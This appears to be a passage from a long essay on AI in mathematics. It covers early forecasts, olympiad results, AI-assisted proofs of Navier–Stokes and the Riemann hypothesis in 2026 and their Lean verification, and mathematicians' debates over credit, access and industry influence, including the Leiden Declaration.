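- slope(K) is a real number that describes the geometry close to the knot. Roughly, it measures how much a path twists around the knot as it travels along it.
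- vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, which is finite in this geometry.
- inj(K), the injectivity radius, is roughly the radius of a ball that fits everywhere in that space, away from the knot, without running into itself.
- c is a constant that is the same for every hyperbolic knot.

The inequality says that the slope is close to twice the signature, unless the volume is large or the injectivity radius is small.

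After training a network to predict σ(K), the researchers used saliency analysis to calculate how strongly its prediction responded to a small change in each input. Buzzard reports that nobody could understand the function the network had learned, but knowing which inputs mattered gave the mathematicians enough of a clue to make conjectures. Their first conjecture was false, but they proved the second.

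Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, objected that ordinary statistical analysis could have provided the same clue. He didn't make this objection to the team's other result, which concerned a conjecture in Williamson's field, representation theory. A network trained on about 20,000 complicated graphs learned to predict simple polynomials with about 98 percent accuracy. Saliency analysis picked out cube-like structures in the graphs, which led people to a new conjecture that would imply the old one for permutations. They checked the new conjecture in over a million cases but didn't prove it.

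Davis thought deep learning was only "another analytic tool in the toolbox of experimental mathematics". Mathematicians have long used computers this way. In the years after Cambridge bought its EDSAC II computer in 1957, Peter Swinnerton-Dyer left it running overnight to count solutions of equations modulo primes. He and Bryan Birch found a pattern in the counts that became one of the best-known conjectures in number theory. Davis's comparison is fair, since in all these cases people had to work out what the pattern meant and whether it was true. Williamson also reached a modest conclusion, that deep learning helped most with the intuitive parts of research, such as spotting patterns or guessing where a counterexample might be.

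### Davis on counting and common sense

Davis's essay for the *Bulletin*, *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (2023), is about much easier problems. In one, George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet 31 cents in exact change, and she then gives him half of her pennies. How much does George have now?

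George must have handed over a quarter and six pennies. Harriet then has ten pennies and returns five, which leaves George with 66 cents. The arithmetic is trivial, but a solver has to understand what happens to coins when somebody gives them away. Davis wrote that at the end of 2022 no AI system could reliably solve elementary problems of this kind.

In a 2021 test on simple word problems, the best of three leading programs solved 51.9 percent of the problems that needed one arithmetic operation. The best score on problems that needed two was 33.9 percent. One program had apparently learned to multiply when a problem contained "every" and to divide when it contained "each", because this often worked in its training data. Davis also tried ChatGPT. It counted seven words in "I am not what I am", and after listing four children with red balloons it gave the total as five.

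Davis called it "not a safe assumption" that such a machine couldn't do research. Chess programs play superbly without being able to discuss an article in a chess journal. He doubted that failures of common sense would matter much for finding formal proofs of precisely stated theorems, but he expected them to matter when people apply mathematics to the world. He suggested, with much less confidence, that such failures might also make it hard for a machine to read human proofs, and that writing intelligible proofs might be easier than reading them.

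### Buzzard's timetable

Buzzard surveyed neural networks, theorem provers and language models and found evidence of machine reasoning only "at a very rudimentary level". He wrote that a machine proving deep conjectures by itself was, for the time being, "science fiction". He added that nobody knew how far things would go.

Language models could reproduce Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Buzzard suggested asking ChatGPT to prove that infinitely many primes end in 7. It would try to adapt Euclid's argument by multiplying some of these primes together, multiplying by 10 and adding 7. The new number ends in 7, so the argument would confidently assume that one of its prime factors does too. But starting from 17 gives 177, which is 3 × 59, and neither factor ends in 7.

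Buzzard thought a proof assistant could help, since a model that wrote its proofs as code would get immediate feedback when a step failed. He saw two difficulties. It is hard to score a partial proof, whereas chess and Go programs can estimate who is winning, and a proof has infinitely many possible next steps. He expected an olympiad gold medal to be "surely still at least a few years away".

By early 2025 a DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. Skuse quotes Buzzard's reaction that, according to the hype, machines had done the olympiad in 2024 and would be earning PhDs in 2025 and "proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026". Buzzard was "slightly sceptical" that the whole thing would work beyond some point. Maia Fraser, who works in both pure mathematics and machine learning and helped edit the *Bulletin* collection, thought machines would quite likely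 be able to do most of the theorem-proving that pure mathematicians do. She described her colleagues as "asleep at the wheel". In 2025 Granville thought that people were hyping AI, but also that most mathematicians were ignoring real change.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with models that solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in English. People set the problems and graded the answers. Buzzard had wondered whether language models or proof assistants would reach gold first. The silver-medal system of 2024 had relied on the proof assistant Lean, and people had to translate the problems into Lean code for it. The 2025 models needed neither Lean nor the translation.

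### Navier–Stokes

Olympiad problems have known solutions that fit on a few pages, whereas the Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years when OpenAI solved it in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system produced the proof.

Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's timeline in a blog post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. On September 1, the company's researchers heard rumors that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. They launched AI agents on all the open ones and a few other important problems. According to the timeline, the agents had a solution to Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

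The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems for almost a year. They were using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it sent its first prompt after hearing about their work. He asked whether its model had been trained on their Codex sessions, where they kept their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, and didn't answer when he asked again about training. Buckmaster credits the basic idea behind his and Alpöge's approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing similar breakdowns in fluids. It's hard to tell from the outside how much the agents relied on earlier human work, since people can learn that a problem is worth trying just from a rumor that someone has solved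 it.

Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". The official problem accepts a breakdown that a smooth outside force helps cause, presumably the loophole he meant. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result with no outside force, which they had obtained with heavy use of AI.

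Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the strategy of this second proof was broadly clear, though the paper still needed work. First, a computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales. Then a rigorous argument shows that an exact solution exists nearby. Tao describes this as one of the routes experts had expected to work.

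OpenAI's proof has a written version and a Lean version, which may be different arguments. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean check therefore doesn't show that the written argument is correct, even though the theorem is correct.

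### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend it to complex values of s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. This would limit how irregular the primes can be, because the number of primes up to x would differ from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x · log x. The generalized hypothesis is the same claim about a family of related functions.

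In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had proved a new result about the subject. Claude had been asked to resolve the hypothesis itself and couldn't, but it produced the new result in the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

Three months later Alpöge released his proof. It came from months of expert-guided work with Claude, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarizes. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge's own account. He started with an easier version of the problem and steered the work toward a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion he considers crucial. Alephzero, by contrast, does its exercises alone overnight.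 OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents came closer to working alone.

Claude and Alpöge didn't produce a proof that people could read. An attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero (2026), *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Buzzard's 2024 essay mentions an earlier machine proof, about algebraic objects called loops, that filled just over 1,000 pages. He assumed nobody would ever read all of it.

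Eight days before the release, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them within a day:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Experts had already vetted it, because mathlib contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge proved it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
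3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Could it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first outsider to compile the code, which has 175,187 modules, and DeDeo was the second. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so AI helped with the verification too, as he notes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Much of the remaining work is to find out why the proof works. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program.

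### Which predictions failed

Most of the pessimistic statements from 2023 were true at the time. ChatGPT couldn't count reliably, and a machine that proved deep conjectures was science fiction. Williamson called reasoning "a central unsolved problem in artificial intelligence", which was also fair. He said his essay would ignore large language models, except to say that they would probably soon work well with proof assistants. They did, and the main results of 2026 came from that combination. Those results don't contradict his advice about the smaller networks he was discussing.

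Buzzard's prediction about the olympiad was too cautious, since the gold medal came less than two years after he submitted his essay. His joke about the timetable looks even worse now. He used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 as an example of where naive extrapolation would lead, though he never said it was impossible, and the year was right. The difficulties he identified were real, but he couldn't tell from them how long they would last. Fraser's forecast looks much better, although proving one very famous theorem doesn't show that machines can do most of what mathematicians do.

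Davis doubted that a lack of common sense would keep machines from proving precisely stated theorems, and he was right about this, the most important point. The machines of 2026 found formal proofs of such theorems. His tentative guess that machines would find writing proofs easier than reading them looks weaker. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours of Vakil's post, several readers had written to him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Finding a gap is easier than understanding a whole proof, but those models could evidently do something useful with a long human proof, while nobody could yet read the written version of Alpöge's proof.

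## Who decides what mathematics is for

Companies owned the models behind the famous proofs of 2026, and people who worked for those companies mostly chose the problems. Michael Harris of Columbia University had been worrying about this kind of arrangement for years. At the 2025 Joint Mathematics Meetings, the main annual conference of American mathematicians, he gave a talk called "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?" In his *Bulletin* essay, *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values* (2024), he criticized his colleagues for failing to "live deliberately", because they think about a mechanical future for mathematics without paying attention to the debates about technology and AI in the wider society. Harris thinks people should ask whose interests AI serves before they ask the usual questions of whether it will work and whether it will be good or bad for mathematics.

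### The exchange with Avigad

"Live deliberately" comes from *Walden*, Henry David Thoreau's book about living alone in a cabin. Avigad put Thoreau on a slide at the 2022 symposium. According to Commelin's comments in the *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, Avigad ended his talk by calling on mathematicians to live their mathematical lives deliberately. Commelin took this to mean that they didn't have to wait to see what Silicon Valley would do. Harris liked the slide so much that he promised to write an essay about it.

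They agreed on the slogan but disagreed about how much control mathematicians have. Avigad wrote after the symposium that he had been very optimistic in public, with remarks such as "it's just technology; we are still in charge." He conceded that there were good reasons for concern and gave smartphones as an example. It's hard to remember how people found each other without them, but too much screen time has harmed people psychologically, and phones have helped harmful communities grow. Avigad thought nobody could stop mathematicians from using a technology they found useful, but that they could think about its harms earlier than people did with phones.

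This is a good argument for planning ahead, but it doesn't show that mathematicians are in charge. People who bought smartphones had little say in how companies designed them. Harris makes a similar complaint in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a newsletter post from August 2026. He had just attended the International Congress of Mathematicians, where speakers treated AI as a "massive exogenous force". Harris attributes it to decisions by "a tiny caste of extremely rich, powerful, and increasingly dangerous individuals".

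They also disagree about taking the industry's money. In 2022 Avigad directed a center for formal mathematics at Carnegie Mellon named after its donor, the technology billionaire Charles Hoskinson. In *Replies to my fan mail*, written early that year, Harris expected Avigad to do what he could to maintain academic standards, but doubted that Hoskinson would welcome criticism. Harris had also heard indirectly about a colleague who shared his reservations about DeepMind's work with mathematicians but couldn't say so publicly after signing a non-disclosure agreement with a Silicon Valley company. For Harris, such agreements ruled out working with Google or other Silicon Valley companies, though he would happily use a deep learning system to finish one of his own projects in representation theory.

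In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad separates worries about AI in general from worries about its effect on mathematics, and discusses the second kind. He had discussed the broader worries elsewhere, including in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025), an essay on the value of mathematical reasoning. Harris doesn't think the two can be separated, and AI companies' reasons for taking an interest in mathematics support his view. Avigad told Quanta Magazine that companies are realizing that the key to general intelligence is combining machine learning with the precision of mathematics. If so, mathematicians who help train these systems are also helping to build products for very different purposes.

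Avigad's and Harris's practical positions have moved closer since 2022. After the sphere-packing quarrel, Avigad told Jesse Han of Math, Inc. at a meeting of DARPA, the US military's research agency, that the company's behavior "wasn't good for anybody". In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), Avigad reports that the people he talks to worry less about losing jobs than about how AI will change the experience of doing mathematics, which is close to Harris's concern. But Avigad argues that the success of theorem-proving systems has obscured a broader vision of what AI can do for mathematics, and he wants mathematicians to engage with it.

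### Work that people do because they like it

At the symposium, Harris described mathematics as "a complex way of life", in contrast to the view that mathematicians produce theorems for a hypothetical market. He meant that mathematics is inseparable from the institutions, histories and stories that shape it. He had earlier written that pure mathematicians value their work for the understanding it brings, and that the worth of this understanding doesn't depend on "the logic of the market". Filippo Nuccio, who formalizes mathematics in Lean, objected that Harris had no right to speak for all mathematicians. Harris agreed, and said he had already called his own sentence "abusive and rather underhanded".

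In the same reply he said he didn't mind other people enjoying formalizing proofs, though it bores him, but he objected to the idea that mathematicians are wrong not to adopt it. Most weren't interested, and he expected this to continue unless money from the technology industry changed who the mathematicians were. By April 2026, Quanta was reporting that some mathematicians were leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and a group of startups.

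In *Knowledge Collapse*, a June 2026 Boston Review essay, Harris argues that mathematical research is one of the few remaining examples of unalienated labor, Karl Marx's idea of work that people do for its own sake and whose results don't belong to somebody else. Harris quotes Pierre Deligne, who chose mathematics when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing." Mathematicians gain understanding from this play and pass it on through proofs, diagrams and definitions that anyone may use. Harris therefore calls mathematics a gift economy, with no trade secrets.

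According to Harris, AI companies want mathematics because they regard it as a step toward artificial general intelligence, and because proving a famous theorem attracts attention and investment. In January 2026, a firm called Handshake AI emailed his department to recruit senior researchers to help train a model to read and summarize scientific papers. The work would take about ten hours a week and pay $185 to $400 an hour. The results would belong to the firm that commissioned the work, and Harris presumes that the experts would never learn its name. He compares them to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, some of whom have earned less than $2 an hour for tasks such as tagging images. The experts would earn far more, but neither group has any control over the product.

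Someone who has just finished a PhD and can't find an academic job would find Handshake's emailed offer harder to refuse than a tenured professor would. Harris's argument is therefore more convincing for younger mathematicians than for the senior ones Handshake wrote to.

He also suspects that hidden work of this kind explains some of what AI systems appear to do by themselves. Tony Feng, a mathematician with extensive experience with the leading models, told him that people overestimate this effect. Feng wrote that most academics who work with the companies only give feedback, and that he didn't impart any of his own expertise when he trained models himself. Outsiders can't easily check either account because the companies keep their training methods secret.

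Harris took his title from an economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In the model, general knowledge can eventually vanish even while everyone gets excellent personal advice from AI, if that advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on their own efforts to learn. Better sharing of what people know makes a collapse less likely.

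Mathematics looks fairly safe by these criteria, at least if Harris has described it correctly. People who do research because they like it won't readily stop, and people in a gift economy share very readily. The danger is that universities will stop paying them, which would leave them less time for mathematics.

Harris had meanwhile been writing his own benchmark, a set of test questions for AI. He posted the first two questions in April 2025 and the full list that July. A year later he was thinking of questions that he found interesting and believed current models could answer, but "moral repugnance" kept him from asking them.

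### Who does the work and who gets the credit

In his *Bulletin* essay, Rodrigo Ochigame also asks how automation might change the distribution of labor and credit in mathematics. Credit for formalization was already a difficult question in 2022. Avigad pointed out in the symposium notes that many mathematicians would call Commelin's work computer science, while computer scientists thought it was clearly mathematics. Neither group felt comfortable judging it. Granville quoted a remark that nobody knew whether this sort of work could lead to an academic post until Commelin found a permanent job at Utrecht. Granville thought Commelin was very hireable, but said that Commelin's achievements were hard to make out in much of the writing about the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

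Williamson learned the term "boundary formation" from Ochigame's symposium talk. It names part of this problem, the way a field separates itself from work it doesn't want to count as its own. Williamson had long felt that some mathematicians were needlessly dismissive of computation, and he now attributed this to insecurity about status rather than a judgment of quality.

AI agents have since taken over some of the encoding, which makes credit harder to assign. Companies train models on libraries such as mathlib, which volunteers helped write. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) want licenses that protect these libraries from unrestricted commercial use without attribution. The five authors, who include Ochigame and Venkatesh, refuse either to assume that technological change is inherently desirable or to idealize the way mathematicians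 work now.

The old system also rewarded formalizers poorly, but volunteers at least had projects they could join. In "The Enshittification of Mathematics" (2026), the philosopher of mathematics Fenner Tanswell imagines a future in which they have none, because AI agents from rival companies quickly finish any project that people open to the public.

After the symposium, Ochigame also suggested using automation to build tools that help people understand difficult results, including those that computers produce. Few people were working on this at the time. Such tools would be very useful now that specialists are trying to learn from proofs that nobody can read in full.

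### Cheng's case for technology

Eugenia Cheng is more hopeful than Harris or Ochigame. She calls behavior "ingressive" if it is individualistic and competitive, and "congressive" if it takes the community into account. Ingressive mathematics is about being first and fastest, while congressive mathematics is about exploring, making connections and bringing more people in. Cheng argues that technology can make mathematics more congressive, partly because it makes some old skills unnecessary. For instance, she doesn't regret the loss of mental arithmetic, because more people can take part without it.

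Most of her examples come from her own career. When she began putting explanations on YouTube, she decided that her classes had to offer more than a video, so she replaced much of her lecturing with discussion and group work. Because mathematicians now share papers online before publication, she concludes that journals mainly confer prestige, and she would keep peer review without them.

Her experience with audience questions suggests that the rules for using a tool can matter as much as the tool. She tried letting audiences submit questions online during talks, hoping to hear from people who didn't like to raise their hands. The competitive people asked even more obnoxious questions and the others still didn't speak up, so she now walks around the room and chats with people. For an online book club, she lets readers ask questions anonymously, but a moderator removes the rude ones before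 she sees them.

Some of the benefits Cheng describes also depend on who owns the technology. She complains that universities pay "ludicrous amounts of money" to publishers for papers that mathematicians write, referee and edit for free. Preprints got around this because anyone can read them at no cost. The best AI models of 2026, like the journals, charge for access. That July, Buzzard wrote on his blog that any PhD student who wasn't paying $200 a month for them was "crazy". He had also learned that Harvard was giving all its PhD students, postdocs and faculty free access to Anthropic's Fable. Students at poorer universities have to pay for access themselves. Venkatesh avoided this problem in his thought experiment by giving everyone a copy of Alephzero.

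Some of what Cheng hoped for is happening for those who do have access. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, says in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that learning a technique from another field used to mean reading a 500-page textbook that might be irrelevant. Now he uses AI to find the results he needs, and he feels more motivated to read them. DeDeo saw a similar benefit in computer-checked proofs, because newcomers wouldn't have to persuade a privileged inner circle to listen.

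Cheng and Harris differ most sharply about teaching. Cheng says that if technology can do her job, she shouldn't hold it back just to keep the job, and she trusts that there will always be things only she can do. Harris told the symposium that automating teaching was a more immediate danger than automating research. Universities employ most mathematicians, and support many graduate students, because they need people to teach. Cheng used the time she saved with videos to teach better, but a university could save money instead by hiring fewer teachers. Her hopes therefore depend on administrators as well as on whoever owns the software.

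### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 people from 10 countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. Commelin and colleagues, who organized the meeting, reported "a genuine diversity of views about basic values". Some participants looked forward to handing the tedious parts of a proof to a computer, while others felt that those parts might contain something essential to the craft. They also disagreed about whether research and teaching should use more formal proof or less.

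The organizers worried most that "means reshape ends", so that mathematicians would come to value whatever the tools happened to do well. They recommended software with open code and community oversight. They also recommended that mathematicians choose test problems, which could show developers what the community cares about.

A smaller group, including Harris and Ochigame, then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which appeared that June. The group describes five threats to mathematics. One is that AI can produce plausible but unreliable proofs, which put more pressure on peer review. The other four concern attribution, access and company influence:

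- **Attribution.** Models trained on published papers often fail to cite the people whose ideas they combine. The group asks mathematicians to search for those sources and to admit it when they can't find them. It also opposes training on authors' work without their consent.
- **Access.** Nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. If committees start to reward the use of AI, researchers who can't get it, or who object to the companies that control it, will lose out. The group wants public computing facilities and laboratories that are independent of industry.
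- **Company influence.** Researchers may choose questions because AI can handle them and not because they are important. Companies also publicize results in press releases before other mathematicians can evaluate them.

The complaint about attribution soon had a prominent example in Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes proof.

By the end of July, more than 3,300 people had signed the text and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it. Terence Tao cites it in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), his paper for the International Congress, and endorsed it wholeheartedly in his public lecture there. Tao also welcomes machine assistance, so signing doesn't commit anyone to Harris's view of the technology. Harris said in Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that mathematicians had rallied behind the text in an unprecedented way.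 None of the signatories at that point listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as their affiliation.

The group produced a statement of shared values even though its members disagreed about basic ones. Harris explains that the paragraphs about industry were a compromise, but everyone in the group agreed on a clause against helping to develop technology for war, oppression, mass surveillance or undermining democracy. He thinks most people who signed agree with most of the text, but not all of it.

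Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales had not signed the Declaration. Both objected to its principle that credit and responsibility belong to people and never to automated systems. They cited the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a result whose rightful author is an AI. Gowers imagines a system that reads the literature, picks its own problems and formalizes its solutions. In that case, he writes, "there would be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for." OpenAI similarly argues that putting a person's name on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. Gowers still called the Declaration "an important and positive contribution".

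Harris replies that an author has to intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof, nobody would call the blocks the author. On responsibility, he points out that courts spent decades deciding who was to blame for the Bhopal gas leak, and nobody proposed blaming the tank. He doesn't expect such arguments to settle the matter, because he thinks communities decide politically who counts as an author. Particle physicists have done this openly. One collaboration ruled in 1988 that all its physicists would be authors of every physics paper, and another required twelve hours of work a week for authorship.

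Much of this disagreement would disappear if mathematicians separated credit from responsibility. A paper could state that a model found the argument and name a person who is responsible for its correctness. The Declaration already calls for such a person and for full disclosure of the tools, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the model's contribution counts as authorship.

At the congress, Harris considered stipulating that nobody may formalize his future papers. Hales told him this would be irresponsible, because his example might eventually lead companies to build bridges that collapse and airplanes that crash. Harris finds that very unlikely and worries more that formalized mathematics will help people build autonomous weapons and mass surveillance systems. He admits he could not enforce the rule.
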